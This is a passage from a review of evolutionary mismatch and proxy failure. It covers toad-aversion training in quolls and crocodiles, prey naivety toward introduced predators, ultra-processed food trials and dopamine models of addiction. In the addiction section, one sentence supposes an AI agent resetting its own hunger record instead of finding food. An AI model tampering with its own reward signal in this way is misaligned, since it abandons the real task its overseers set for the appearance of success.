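| Males | 0.88 | 0.58 |

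Training helped both sexes, but these figures overstate how many quolls died. They measure *apparent* survival, which also counts an animal that leaves the area as lost. At a daily survival rate of 0.58, fewer than 1% of untrained males would remain after ten days, yet the team found only five of the 17 dead. It is therefore more certain that training helped than how much it helped.

Toads killed all five of those males and two trained ones. The team confirmed no female deaths from toads, so it is unclear why trained females survived longer than untrained ones. Females are more cautious with large, unfamiliar prey and may learn from an encounter that would kill a male. Some deaths from toads may have gone undetected. Thiabendazole is also a worming drug, so it might have improved the trained quolls' health, although all the quolls had received another anti-parasite treatment.

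The two trained males died after attacking large toads. O'Donnell and colleagues suggest that the dose may have been too low to make them ill, or that the size, sound and movement of a large toad outweighed what they had learned from a tiny dead one. If the second explanation is right, the learned aversion also failed out of distribution, because the large toads were too different from the one used in training.

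### Baits for wild crocodiles

Toads have cut some populations of freshwater crocodiles by more than 70%. In *Taste aversion training can educate free-ranging crocodiles against toxic invaders*, Ward-Fear, Bruny and colleagues (2024) tried to train whole populations in north-western Australia to avoid toads. Working with the Bunuba Rangers, they put out 2,395 baits at four sites, covering all four in September and October 2021 and two of them again in 2022. They left only one other site, Roundwater, unbaited because they expected heavy losses at any site without baits.

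Each bait was a toad carcass without its head, glands or internal organs, injected with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. The baits hung just above the water for five nights in a row. On the first and last days, the team also hung chicken necks to tell an aversion to toads from a full stomach.

Crocodiles took 92% of the toad baits on the first day and 51% on the fifth. They also took less chicken, but the drop was smaller. At one crowded, isolated pool, the share they took fell from 96% to 26% for toad baits and from 92% to 76% for chicken between the first and fifth days.

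The most detailed death records come from Danggu, a gorge where rangers run boat tours three times a day in the dry season. Toads arrived there in 2019, two years before the baiting. The percentages are deaths as a share of the local population.

| Year | Deaths at Danggu | Deaths at Roundwater, unbaited |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 60 (33%) | No figure |
| 2020 | 63 (30%) | 6 (20%) |
| 2021 | 12, including 3 after baiting (1.5%) | 8 (40%) |
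| 2022 | 21 (11%) | 8 (36%) |

Ward-Fear and colleagues report that deaths at Danggu fell by 95% immediately after baiting, from 63 to 3, but the 63 covers a whole season and the 3 covers only the end of one. Nine of the 12 deaths in 2021 came before the baiting finished, so deaths may already have been falling for other reasons. Two years of heavy losses could have removed the crocodiles most inclined to eat toads. Deaths did not fall at Roundwater, but it held only about 22 crocodiles.

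At the other three baited sites, where toads had only just arrived, the team recorded eight deaths before or during the baiting and none afterwards. A toad invasion usually kills many crocodiles, so this supports the idea that the training worked, although none of these sites had an unbaited site nearby for comparison. The team could not identify individual crocodiles, so they could not check whether those that took baits were the ones that survived.

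The protection seems to fade. Danggu had no second round of baits, and deaths rose there in 2022. Untrained crocodiles may have moved in from the rest of the river, or trained ones may have forgotten. At the sites with a second round, crocodiles took many baits at first but stopped sooner than in the first year, which suggests that some had forgotten and quickly relearned.

Crocodiles can also come to avoid toads without baits. Aiyer, Shine and colleagues (2022), in *Shifts in the foraging tactics of crocodiles following invasion by toxic prey*, offered wild crocodiles harmless pieces of toad and chicken. Where toads had lived for eight years, crocodiles took 19 pieces of chicken and 5 of toad. Where there were no toads, they took 290 pieces of chicken and 262 of toad. Newly hatched crocodiles from different areas are equally willing to eat toads, which suggests that the avoidance is learned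 more than inherited. Crocodiles living with toads also took most of their food over water, where they may be able to rinse out the poison and survive.

### Learning that leads into a trap

Learning can also create a trap. Greggor and colleagues give the example of gannets and other seabirds that learn to follow fishing boats and eat the discarded catch. The adults get a meal with little flying, but the food is poor quality and unsuitable for their chicks.

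An adult gannet meets all four conditions for learning: it notices the boat, survives the meal, gets its reward at once and can easily connect the reward to the boat. But it learns from its own easy meal, while the target is surviving offspring. To escape the trap, it would have to learn to avoid something that rewards it every time. Feedback can therefore correct a proxy goal only if the learner experiences damage to the target as something bad. Nausea provides that experience for a planigale, but food that damages human health over decades may give no such warning.

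## Prey that meet imported predators

Fear often still protects prey when the predator is new. A mouse whose ancestors never met a fox may still avoid the smell of one. This helps because a mouse that had to learn about foxes by meeting them might not survive. Like thirst, fear works through a proxy goal, and its cues include a predator's scent, shape and movement.

People have brought foxes, cats, rats and mink to places that had no such predators, and some local prey have fared badly. After people introduced Nile perch to Lake Victoria in the 1950s, 40% of the lake's native cichlid fish species disappeared within two decades. Biologists often attribute such losses to *prey naivety*, the failure to recognise a new predator or to respond to it appropriately. Naivety harms an animal to the extent that it is less likely to survive and breed than one that responds well. Most of the experiments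 below instead measure wariness, such as time spent on the lookout, but a wary animal can still be eaten.

### Two hypotheses about which prey will cope

*Predicting Predator Recognition in a Changing World* (Carthey and Blumstein, 2017) sets out eight hypotheses, including the *archetype hypothesis*, which predicts that prey will recognise and respond to a new predator if it belongs to the same archetype as one they already know. An archetype is a group of predators that the same defences work against. Taken literally, this makes the hypothesis nearly true by definition, because a new predator that defeats the prey's defences can't belong to a familiar archetype. To get a testable prediction, biologists usually treat each taxonomic family as an archetype. Foxes and dingoes then share an archetype because both belong to the dog family, and cats belong to another.

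The second hypothesis predicts that prey whose ancestors lived among many kinds of predator will respond better to new ones. According to *Using effect size benchmarks to assess when alien impacts are actually alien*, the biologists Cox and Lima argued that land and sea animals have met many waves of newcomers as species spread between regions, whereas freshwater animals have been more isolated. Freshwater prey should therefore be the most vulnerable.

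According to the related *multipredator hypothesis*, prey keep their defences against a vanished predator as long as other predators remain. An animal that recognised only one of its two predators would do worse than one that recognised both, so selection should tie the two defences together. If one predator disappears, the remaining predator then keeps both defences in use.

Some evidence supports the first hypothesis. *Does Historical Coexistence with Dingoes Explain Current Avoidance of Domestic Dogs?* reports that island bandicoots (rabbit-sized marsupials) are naive to dogs, unlike bandicoots on the Australian mainland, where dingoes have lived for about 4,000 years. Results for lizards conflict. On one island where Pacific rats had lived for about 3,000 years, skinks also avoided black rats, which arrived later, possibly because living with the first species had prepared them for the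 second. But other Pacific island skinks with an equally long history with Pacific rats responded to the smell of that species but not to that of black rats.

Predators that look alike to a biologist may smell different to their prey. In *Novel predators emit novel cues*, Carthey, Bucknall and colleagues (2017) compared the chemicals given off by the urine, droppings and bedding of Australian carnivores. Three were marsupials, which native prey have always lived with, and four were placental mammals (dingoes, dogs, foxes and cats). The statistic they used, which is close to 0 when two groups overlap and 1 when they are entirely separate, was 0.54 for urine, 0.37 for droppings and 0.24 for bedding. No single chemical accounted for more than 2.6% of the difference between any two groups.

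The smells of dingoes and dogs were indistinguishable, which fits the bandicoot result. Fox urine and droppings differed from those of dingoes, but fox bedding did not, and fox droppings did not differ detectably from those of Tasmanian devils. Whether a fox smells like a familiar predator may therefore depend on which of its traces an animal finds. Carthey and colleagues measured chemicals but not how prey reacted, so a difference their instruments detected may have little effect on a bandicoot. They also note that no single "meat-eater" chemical has frightened every kind of prey tested with it, so prey probably can't rely on one universal sign of danger.

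### Whether prey fear imported predators less

Anton, Geraldi and colleagues (2020), in *Global determinants of prey naiveté to exotic predators*, combined the results of 40 studies. Prey were naive overall in the sea and in fresh water, but not on land. Naivety was strongest where the new predator had no native relative in the same genus. It faded with time, and Anton and colleagues estimate that prey take about 200 generations on average to show defensive behaviour towards a new predator.

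In *Lack of anti-predator recognition in a marine isopod* (Yli-Renko, Pettay and Vesakoski, 2022), a small crustacean that had no evolutionary history with shore-dwelling crabs did not recognise an invading crab that was killing it in large numbers.

Land mammals, by contrast, can recognise imported predators, even in Australia, which has the world's worst record of mammal extinctions. *Australian native mammals recognise and respond to alien predators* (Banks, Carthey and Bytheway, 2018) analysed 94 responses to predator cues. Native mammals consistently recognised foxes as a threat, possibly because of their long experience with dingoes. They also responded consistently to cats, but in four of the seven cat studies they took more risks.

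Wallach, Ramp and colleagues (2022), in *Savviness of prey to introduced predators*, went further and questioned whether shared history matters at all for prey that already live alongside a predator. They collected 26 studies, containing 134 experiments, of how 36 species of small wild mammal reacted to the scent of a medium-sized predator. They then tested four predictions of the naivety hypothesis:

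1. Prey are warier of native predators than of introduced ones.
2. They are least wary of introduced predators that differ most from native ones.
3. They are warier of introduced predators that arrived longer ago.
4. They are warier of more dangerous predators, but only if those predators are native.

Wallach and colleagues would have counted any one of these as support, but they found none of them. Wariness depended on the predator's size relative to the prey, but this was true for both native and introduced predators.

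A field experiment in three deserts supports the same conclusion. For *Prey responses to foxes are not determined by nativeness*, Wooster, Ramp and colleagues (2024) put out trays of sand mixed with 30 pieces of peanut in Australia, where foxes are introduced, and in Israel and California, where they are native. After two days of baseline recording, they placed droppings from either a fox or a local plant-eater beside each tray and filmed the small mammals that came to feed. Animals in all three deserts became more vigilant near fox droppings. The Australian animals cut their time at the trays more than the others did, but they ate no fewer pieces.

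The experiment has weak points. The Californian site had kit foxes, a different species, and all the droppings used there came from one captive male. The Australian trays were closer together, so fewer individual animals may have visited them. But these flaws seem unlikely to have made naive Australian mammals look warier than mammals that evolved with foxes.

### What could reconcile the findings

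The meta-analyses' results for land differ less than they seem to, because Anton and colleagues also found no overall naivety on land. The remaining dispute is whether a predator's relatives and the time since its arrival affect prey naivety.

The answer may lie partly in which animals the researchers counted. Wallach and colleagues included only wild prey living alongside the predator, and they argue that earlier analyses obscured the pattern by mixing experienced and inexperienced animals. This sample can show whether naivety persists, but not how the first generation responded. It also leaves out any species that failed to adapt and died out. Researchers have attributed the extinction of 13 Australian mammal species to foxes, and nobody can now test whether those species recognised a fox.

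The time since predators arrived may also matter. Foxes had lived at Wooster's two Australian sites for 104 and 108 years, which is a little over 200 generations if desert mice have two a year. Those mice could once have been naive and since lost their naivety. But Wallach and colleagues found no trend with time, which fits this explanation only if most of the change comes early. Sometimes it does. Wallach and colleagues describe burrowing bettongs, another small marsupial, that became warier within 18 months of exposure to cats, either because they learned or because the less wary ones died.

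Studies also differ in how they measure relatedness. Anton and colleagues measured it by genus, which makes the fox an unfamiliar predator in Australia because no native species shared its genus. Measured by family, the fox is familiar, because the dingo belongs to the same family. Australian mammals' fear of foxes therefore counts against the importance of relatives if relatedness is measured by genus, but supports it if relatedness is measured by family.

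Recognition is also only the start of a successful defence. Wooster and colleagues describe a scale with four levels of naivety:

1. Prey do not recognise the predator.
2. They recognise it but respond in an inappropriate way, for instance by freezing when the predator hunts by scent.
3. They respond in a suitable way that does not work, such as trying to outrun a faster animal.
4. They respond too strongly and lose feeding time.

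European water voles are at the third level. Hiding in their burrows protects them from the native European mink, but female American mink are small enough to follow them in. *Multi-trophic native and non-native prey naïveté shape marine invasion success* describes the first and third levels in a single food chain. Clams on an invaded shore did not recognise a newly arrived crab. The crab recognised one of its local predators, but its defence was ineffective. When the researchers tethered crabs in the field for 24 hours, predators ate all the newly arrived crabs but only one individual from each of two longer-established species.

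The risk-taking that Banks and colleagues found near cat scent could be a failure at the second level, though seven studies are too few to be sure. An experiment that only measures whether an animal reacts would count all these responses as recognition. Anton, Banks and Wallach could therefore all be right about what they measured, even though imported predators continue to kill prey.

Sometimes the main problem may be the number of predators rather than the prey's behaviour. *Harnessing natural selection to tackle the problem of prey naïveté* points out that introduced predators often reach very high densities, partly because they have left their own predators and parasites behind. Prey that respond well to each predator can still decline if they meet too many. So a falling population is poor evidence that fear has failed to generalise. A strong reaction to scent is also poor evidence of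 successful generalisation.

### How the costs of past mistakes shape new ones

Signal detection theory, which helps explain why water insects land so readily on roads, also explains why fear tends to generalise. An animal hears a rustle that may be a predator or the wind. Let p be the probability of danger given what it has heard. Let C(flee) be the cost of fleeing when there is no danger, mainly lost feeding, and C(ignore) the cost of staying when there is. On average, needless flight costs (1 − p) × C(flee) and staying costs p × C(ignore). Fleeing is therefore the better choice when

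p > C(flee) / (C(flee) + C(ignore)).

If a needless flight does 1 unit of harm and ignoring a predator does 99, the threshold for fleeing is a 1% chance that a predator is present. An animal that flees at exactly this risk will be wrong 99 times out of 100 and still makes the best choice available.

An animal can't read p directly, so selection has to set a threshold on the cue. Trimmer, Ehlman and Sih (2017), in *Predicting behavioural responses to novel organisms*, give the rule for the best cue threshold. It is the cue strength x at which

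P(x | danger) / P(x | safety) = [(1 − d) / d] × [C(flee) / C(ignore)],

where d is how often danger is present. In their basic example d is 10%, and the cue follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 2 when a predator is present and on 0 when none is. With costs of 1 and 99, the right-hand side is 9/99 and the best threshold works out at −0.2. If the two mistakes cost the same, the right-hand side is 9 and the threshold is 2.1.

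Suppose a new species arrives whose cue is centred on 1, halfway between safety and danger. For each threshold, the table gives the chance that an animal with that threshold will flee.

| Source of the cue | Centre of the cue | Costs of 1 and 99 | Equal costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No predator | 0 | 58% | 2% |
| New species | 1 | 88% | 14% |
| Native predator | 2 | 99% | 46% |

The animal responds only to the cue, so it is equally likely to treat a new species as dangerous whether or not it is. If the new species hunts it, an animal that evolved where missing a predator was much worse than a false alarm makes the wrong choice 12% of the time, and one that evolved where the two mistakes were equally harmful does so 86% of the time. If the new species is harmless, the error rates are 88% and 14%. The relative harm of past mistakes thus determines which mistakes an animal will tend to make in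 new conditions, and most prey will tend to be too fearful.

Too much fear can harm prey. Trimmer and colleagues simulated prey that meet harmless newcomers, such as ecotourists, but keep their old thresholds. In each period an animal either hid and lost one unit of energy, or fed and gained one. It reproduced when it reached ten units, and it became bolder as its energy ran low. Before the newcomers arrived, an animal lived for about 260 periods and reproduced about four times.

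The newcomers never attacked and no prey starved, but more prey died. Each needless flight used up energy, and hungry animals then had to feed despite signs of danger, so real predators caught them more often. Reproduction could fall even more than lifespan. The losses could be large even when the newcomer's cue was only halfway between a cue of safety and a cue of danger. They were greater where fleeing was a reliable escape from real predators, because such prey had evolved to flee more readily. A harmless tourist is a distinguishing situation for fear, because fear drives the animal to flee when it needs to keep eating to survive.

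The model assumes that thresholds do not change. Real animals can get used to harmless visitors, though Trimmer and colleagues note that this is often slow and sometimes never happens.

### How far a broad past protects prey

The same rule shows why a history with few predators is dangerous. If the costs stay at 1 and 99 but predators are present only 0.1% of the time, as they might be on a remote island, almost every alarm is false. The best threshold therefore rises from −0.2 to about 2.2, and the chance of fleeing from the new species falls from 88% to 12%.

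Fear fades where predators are absent. Wallach and colleagues report that northern quolls became less responsive to the scent of dingoes and cats after 13 years on an island without either. Tammar wallabies provide a more direct test of the multipredator hypothesis. Carthey and Blumstein report that wallabies kept the ability to respond to mammalian predators on islands that had predators other than mammals, but lost it on islands with no predators.

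This comparison is between prey that had some predators and prey that had none. There is weaker evidence that living with many kinds of predators protects prey better than living with a few. Cox and Lima's argument implies that marine prey should cope with introduced predators about as well as land prey, but Anton and colleagues found marine prey naive. The prediction was right for fresh water and land but wrong for the sea, which covers most of the planet and has received many introduced species.

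Theory also gives only qualified support. In *Prey Responses to Exotic Predators*, Ehlman, Trimmer and Sih (2019) extended the signal-detection model to new predators. A history with more numerous or more varied predators reduced the harm from some new predators but increased it under some conditions. Prey that had always found it easy to tell danger from safety could also be more vulnerable. In the example above, moving the native predator's cue from 2 to 4 makes that predator much easier to recognise. The best threshold then rises to 1.4, because the animal no longer needs to flee from faint signs. The animal performs almost perfectly in familiar conditions, but its chance of fleeing from the same new species drops from 88% to 34%.

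The effect of having lived with many kinds of predator is also hard to separate from the effect of having lived with one like the newcomer. A species that has known more kinds is more likely to have known a similar one, so it could do better without any general skill at spotting danger. Separating the two effects would require comparing prey that differ in how many predators they have known but not in how closely any of those predators resembles the new one. None of the studies above does this, although researchers can run a similar comparison on game-playing AI agents by varying the number of training levels. For wild prey, the evidence is fairly good that living with some predators preserves a fear that extends to others, mixed on whether having known a close relative of the newcomer helps, and weak on whether variety itself protects prey from a predator unlike any they have known.

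## Human appetite for food and drugs

Human appetite is a less reliable guide than the fear that often still protects prey, but a better one than the attraction that leads mayflies to lay eggs on roads. Taste draws people to energy-rich food, and fullness makes them stop. Both evolved around foods that nobody had designed, but now respond to products that companies design to sell. Drugs are a more extreme case because they can act on the brain's reward system even when no food or other useful object is present.

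Harm here means damage to health. The baseline for food is a diet that keeps a person's weight healthy, and the baseline for drugs is not taking them. Measuring reproductive fitness instead would miss much of the damage, which often comes after people have had their children.

### What starts a meal and what ends it

Yong, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition*, describe the taste for sweetness as a simple rule to eat food immediately if it tastes sweet. Comparisons between species support the idea that species keep this taste because of their diet. Cats eat almost nothing but meat, and Li and colleagues (2005) found in *Pseudogenization of a Sweet-Receptor Gene Accounts for Cats' Indifference toward Sugar* that cats have a broken version of a gene needed to taste sugar.

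When researchers offer sugar water of increasing strength, some people like it more and more, but many prefer a moderate strength. Food developers call the best-liked level the "bliss point". For many people, liking therefore peaks as sweetness increases, whereas most of the flies that land on polarizing surfaces show no such peak in their response. A company that wants to sell more has to find the bliss point, and adding more sugar may overshoot it.

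Satiation depends on several signals. The stomach stretches as it fills, and the gut releases hormones that reduce hunger, including GLP-1. Fat tissue releases another hormone, leptin, which signals longer-term energy stores to the brain. Flynn, Hall and colleagues (2022), in *Time to revisit the passive overconsumption hypothesis?*, found that people are sensitive to calories in energy-rich meals, so satiation adjusts at least partly to calorie-dense food. This finding contradicts some researchers' suspicion that people judge a meal mainly by its weight or volume and so overeat whenever food has many calories per gram.

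### Feeding trials

Most recent trials concern *ultra-processed* foods, which are industrial products that combine food extracts with additives. Examples include sweets, mass-produced bread and many breakfast cereals. According to *What Big Food really doesn’t want you to know about ultra-processed snacks* (Ong, 2026), these foods make up 55% of the diet in the United States and 57% in Britain, and about two-thirds of teenagers’ diets in both countries.

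*Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain* (Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues, 2019) reports the first randomized trial of ultra-processed diets. Twenty adults lived in a US hospital ward for four weeks and ate an ultra-processed diet for two weeks and an unprocessed one for the other two, in random order. Staff served each person about twice the food they needed and let them eat as much or as little as they liked. The two menus offered similar amounts of calories, fat, fibre and carbohydrate.

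People ate 508 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet. They gained 0.9 kg on it and lost 0.9 kg on the other diet. The extra calories came from carbohydrate and fat, while protein intake stayed the same. One explanation is that people keep eating until they have had enough protein, and the ultra-processed menu contained slightly less of it. Hall and colleagues calculate that this could account for at most half the extra calories.

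People rated the two diets as about equally pleasant and reported similar hunger and fullness on both. This fits poorly with the view that processed food works as a supernormal stimulus, since an exaggerated cue should make the food more attractive. People also showed signs of restraint, as their intake on the ultra-processed diet fell by about 25 calories each day. On the one day a week they spent in a sealed chamber that measured energy use, they ate almost the same amount on both diets (2,651 and 2,627 calories). The chamber days had their own menus, so the effect may depend on the dishes served.

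Three later trials also compared ultra-processed diets with less processed ones. Hamano and colleagues (2024) ran theirs in Japan, and Preston and colleagues (2025) studied young men. *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines* (Dicken, Jassil and colleagues, 2025) reports the longest of the three, which took place in England.

| Trial | People | Time on each diet | Calories on the ultra-processed diet | Weight |
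|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall and colleagues | 20 adults | 2 weeks | 508 a day more | Rose 0.9 kg; fell 0.9 kg on the other diet |
| Hamano and colleagues | 9 men | 1 week | 814 a day more | Rose 1.1 kg more than on the other diet |
| Preston and colleagues | 43 men | 3 weeks | No significant difference | No significant change; fell on the other diet |
| Dicken and colleagues | 55 adults | 8 weeks | 327 a day more, self-reported | Fell 1.1%; fell 2.1% on the other diet |

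The Japanese result is the largest and the least certain. *Interpreting ultraprocessed food trial evidence* (2026) points to the tiny sample and to a large difference in fibre between the diets. Preston's trial is weak evidence in the other direction. According to *A Critical Review of the Science on “Highly” Processed Food Intake* (2026), Preston's team assigned the men to either adequate or excess calories, so appetite could make less difference, and did not objectively check what they ate.

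Dicken and colleagues recruited overweight adults who got at least half of their calories from ultra-processed food. Both diets in the trial followed official British advice on healthy eating. People lost weight on both, but about twice as much on the minimally processed diet, which also reduced their cravings more. They liked the flavours of the minimally processed food less, which may partly explain the difference. Whether the ultra-processed diet did harm depends on whether it is compared with the minimally processed diet or with what people ate before the trial.

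### Why people ate more

Eating speed is one likely cause. Fullness takes time to develop, so fast eaters swallow more before they feel full. In Hall's trial, people ate the ultra-processed meals at 48 calories a minute and the unprocessed ones at 31. If fullness lagged ten minutes behind eating, the faster rate would add 17 × 10 = 170 calories to each meal, or 510 over three meals. That is almost exactly the difference Hall found, but the ten-minute lag is only an illustration, and other evidence suggests that speed is not the whole explanation.

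Forde, Heuven and colleagues (2025), in *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets*, tested speed more directly. They gave 41 adults two diets for two weeks each, one of foods whose texture slows eating and one of foods that people eat quickly. Both diets were about 95% ultra-processed and had equal calories per gram, and people liked them equally. People ate 369 fewer calories a day on the slow diet, and the gap did not shrink over the two weeks. The slow diet contained less fat and more protein, but Forde and colleagues found that this did not explain the result. Body weight did not differ between the diets. *The sustained effect of texture-based eating rate on food intake* (2026) likewise found that, over 11 days, people did not make up for slower, smaller meals by eating more later.

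In *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake*, Brunstrom, Schatzker and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed Hall's data to find out why people consumed so few calories on the unprocessed diet. Not counting drinks and snacks, people ate 57% more food by weight on that diet but 330 fewer calories a day. If slow eating had simply made them stop sooner, they should have eaten less food by weight. Instead, they filled up on fruit and vegetables and left pasta, steak and potatoes on the plate.

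Brunstrom and colleagues also measured how evenly each meal's energy was split between carbohydrate and fat. If x is carbohydrate's share of the energy from the two, their index is

B = 1 − |2x − 1|.

A meal scores 0 if all its energy comes from one of the two, 0.5 if the split is three to one, and 1 if it is even. Ultra-processed lunches averaged 0.82 and unprocessed ones 0.74, and people ate more calories at meals with higher scores. In a statistical model, this score and the share of energy from fruit and vegetables together accounted for 88% of the 330-calorie difference.

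Brunstrom and colleagues propose that people ate the vegetables to get vitamins and minerals. In unprocessed food these come largely from bulky, low-calorie plants, so getting enough of them limits calories. Manufacturers add vitamins to processed food, so fortified pancakes provide calories and vitamins together. If this is right, the appetite for vitamins and minerals used to restrain the appetite for calories, and fortification removed that restraint. But the researchers devised the analysis after the trial, and it does not identify how people would sense which nutrients they lack. People also ate 99% of the blueberries and only 25% of the side salad, which fits a liking for fruit at least as well as a search for vitamins.

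These findings make it doubtful that factory processing is harmful in itself. *Exposure to processing from ultraprocessed diets and in feeding studies* (2026) argues that calories per gram could explain the results of all three feeding trials it examined. *Public health policy should be grounded in established evidence that acknowledges uncertainty* (2026) points out that a homemade chocolate cake can have as many calories per gram as a factory-made one. *What if we’ve got ultra-processed foods wrong?* (Ball, 2026) describes a reanalysis by Danish, Dutch and British researchers who judged the evidence against processing itself weak at best. The researchers suggest that some people ate less on the less processed diets because the food was unfamiliar, though Hall's participants found both diets about equally familiar. A decisive trial would vary the processing while keeping nutrients, calorie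 density and texture the same.

Mismatch depends little on whether a factory or a home kitchen makes the food. Soft, energy-dense meals that combine fat with carbohydrate were probably rare for most of human history, and the trials show that people can overeat such meals before they feel full.

### Evidence from whole populations

A two-week trial can't show whether a change in diet explains obesity across a society. The Turkana of Kenya are traditionally nomadic herders, and in *Urbanization and market integration have strong, nonlinear effects on cardiometabolic health in the Turkana* (2020), Lea and colleagues compared those who still herded with those who had stopped. Former herders in cities had worse heart and metabolic health than current herders, partly because they ate more refined carbohydrate, while those who stayed in the countryside were about as healthy as current herders. Being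 born in a city also predicted poorer health in adulthood. Because everyone in the study was Turkana, differences in ancestry are an unlikely explanation, though people who move to cities may differ in other ways.

City life changes exercise as well as diet. *Energy expenditure and obesity across the economic spectrum* (McGrosky, Pontzer and colleagues, 2025) separates their effects on obesity using measurements of energy use in 4,213 adults from 34 populations, including hunter-gatherers, herders, farmers and office workers. People in richer populations were fatter, but they also burned more calories in total because their bodies were larger. After adjustment for body size, energy use was about 6 to 11% lower in richer populations, and this accounted for only about a tenth of their extra obesity. In the 25 populations with data on diet, body fat was higher where people ate more ultra-processed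 food.

This fits the finding that exercise protects the heart, because exercise can prevent heart disease without preventing obesity. McGrosky and colleagues estimated food intake indirectly, and populations that eat more processed food differ in many other ways. Still, their result and the feeding trials both suggest that diet contributes more to obesity than inactivity does.

Obesity meets the first criterion for a mismatch because it is more common in industrial conditions. It largely meets the second because changes in diet make people eat more, though researchers still dispute which features of the diet matter most. The third criterion is a mechanism, and the evidence is stronger for fast eating and delayed fullness than for any proposed genetic history.

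The best-known genetic account is the "thrifty genotype" hypothesis, proposed by the geneticist James Neel in the 1960s, which holds that famines favoured people who stored fat efficiently and that their descendants now store too much. *The Evolutionary Misfit* (Amatori, 2025) summarizes the objections that the hypothesis overestimates how often famines struck and how strongly they acted on human genes, and that it neglects the many genes involved in metabolism. The Samoan variant that raises the risk of obesity but lowers that of diabetes also fits the hypothesis poorly. There is good evidence that people evolved to like sweet and fatty food because it provided energy, but the claim that repeated famine made them prone to obesity remains conjecture.

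### How drugs reach the reward system

Sweet food at least contains energy, but a drug can provide the signal of a benefit without the benefit. Sacco (2024), in *It's the biology, stupid! Proxy failures in economic decision making*, explains that bursts of the brain chemical dopamine signal the difference between the reward an animal expected and the one it received. The animal uses this difference to learn what is worth pursuing. Drugs of abuse raise dopamine artificially, so the brain overvalues whatever accompanied them. An AI agent would do something similar if it reset its own record of hunger instead of finding food.

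David Redish turned this idea into a model in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004). Let V be the value an animal expects from an action and r the reward it gets. In ordinary learning the error is

δ = r − V,

and after each try V rises by a fraction α of the error. Once V equals r, the error is zero and learning stops. In a simplified version of Redish's model, a drug adds a surge of dopamine, D, that expectation cannot cancel:

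δ = max(r − V + D, D).

The error now never falls below D. With r = 10, D = 1 and α = 0.1, the value of food levels off at 10, but the drug's value passes 10 and then keeps rising by 0.1 with every dose. The response is open-ended, and the growth is in the drug's learned value rather than in a reaction to a stronger cue.

Experiments with rats contradict one prediction of the model. When one signal already predicts food, an animal normally learns little about a second signal that appears alongside it. If cocaine always produced a positive error, rats should still learn about the second signal when the reward is cocaine. In *Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus* (2007), Panlilio and colleagues found that they did not. Drugs also do not always outcompete natural rewards. In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward* (2007), Lenoir and colleagues let rats choose between intravenous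 cocaine and water sweetened with saccharin, which has no calories, and 94% preferred the saccharin.

### Whether drugs are new to humans

In *Psychoactive Drug Use in Evolutionary Perspective* (1997), Randolph Nesse and Kent Berridge argued that pure drugs and direct routes such as injection are new in human evolution and inherently harmful. Drugs that produce pleasure falsely signal a fitness benefit. They also act on "wanting" separately from "liking", so a person can crave a drug that no longer brings much pleasure.

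Sullivan, Hagen and Hammerstein (2008), in *Revealing the paradox of drug reward in human evolution*, doubted that the novelty of drugs explains why people find them rewarding. Many common drugs are poisons that plants evolved as a defence against animals that eat them, such as nicotine in tobacco and cocaine in coca, so it is puzzling that they reward people. Human ancestors ate plants containing such toxins for millions of years and evolved enzymes to break them down. On this view, people may even have benefited from small doses, for example because nicotine kills parasitic worms.

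Evidence on alcohol supports the claim that humans and their ancestors have long been exposed to drugs. In *Hominids adapted to metabolize ethanol long before human-directed fermentation*, Carrigan and colleagues (2015) traced a mutation that made one human digestive enzyme about 40 times better at breaking down alcohol. It arose roughly 10 million years ago in an ancestor shared with chimpanzees and gorillas, possibly when that ancestor began eating fermenting fruit from the ground. The case is weaker for tobacco, which grew in the Americas and reached most of the world only in the last few centuries.

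Much of the disagreement concerns what counts as new. Human ancestors could have been exposed to many plant toxins without being exposed to distilled spirits, cigarettes or injected heroin. An enzyme that can break down the toxin in a chewed leaf may not prevent a rapid surge of the drug in the brain when it is taken in one of these newer forms. Nesse and Berridge's argument about dose and speed is therefore well supported, but long exposure to the plants themselves makes it harder to explain drug use by novelty alone. Neither account explains why most people who try a drug do not become dependent on it.

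### How many users become dependent

Two analyses of large US surveys estimated how many drug users develop dependence. *Comparative Epidemiology of Dependence on Tobacco, Alcohol, Controlled Substances, and Inhalants* (Anthony, Warner and Kessler, 1994) counted people who had become dependent by the time of the interview. *Probability and predictors of transition from first use to dependence on nicotine, alcohol, cannabis, and cocaine* (Lopez-Quintero and colleagues, 2011) estimated users' lifetime risk of dependence.

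| Substance | Anthony and colleagues | Lopez-Quintero and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tobacco or nicotine | 32% | 68% |
| Heroin | 23% | Not studied |
| Cocaine | 17% | 21% |
| Alcohol | 15% | 23% |
| Cannabis | 9% | 9% |

The two figures for tobacco differ so much partly because the later survey left out people who had smoked only a few cigarettes. For the other substances, at least three-quarters of users never became dependent. These shares do not measure all the harm, since an occasional user can die of an overdose. They also describe only people who chose to try each drug, and others might have fared better or worse.

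Circumstances also affect addiction. The sociologist Lee Robins followed US soldiers who had become addicted to heroin or opium in Vietnam, where the drugs were cheap and pure. Only about 5% of them were addicted again within ten months of coming home, where their surroundings were different and the drugs were harder to get.

### Harm that arrives late

A cigarette rewards a smoker within seconds, while lung cancer usually takes decades to develop. One condition for learning to escape a trap is that the outcome follows soon after the choice, and lung cancer comes too late to meet it.

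Natural selection is also poor at correcting harm that comes late in life. Amatori explains that selection acts most strongly on traits that affect reproduction and weakens once an animal has reproduced. It can favour a gene that causes disease in old age if the same gene helps earlier in life. Hunter-gatherers sometimes lived into their 60s and 70s, but far more people now reach the ages at which chronic diseases are common.

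Some harm appears early. Ong describes Bryce Martinez, an American who developed type 2 diabetes and fatty liver disease at 16 after a childhood full of processed snacks. But his illness still came after years of eating them, and no single snack made him sick enough that he learned to avoid the next one.

### Sellers who gain from the divergence

Asphalt attracts mayflies by accident, but food and drug companies earn more when people consume more, and they can change a product and see whether sales rise. A company that keeps whichever recipe sells best may find cases where what people want to consume is bad for their health, even if it isn't looking for them.

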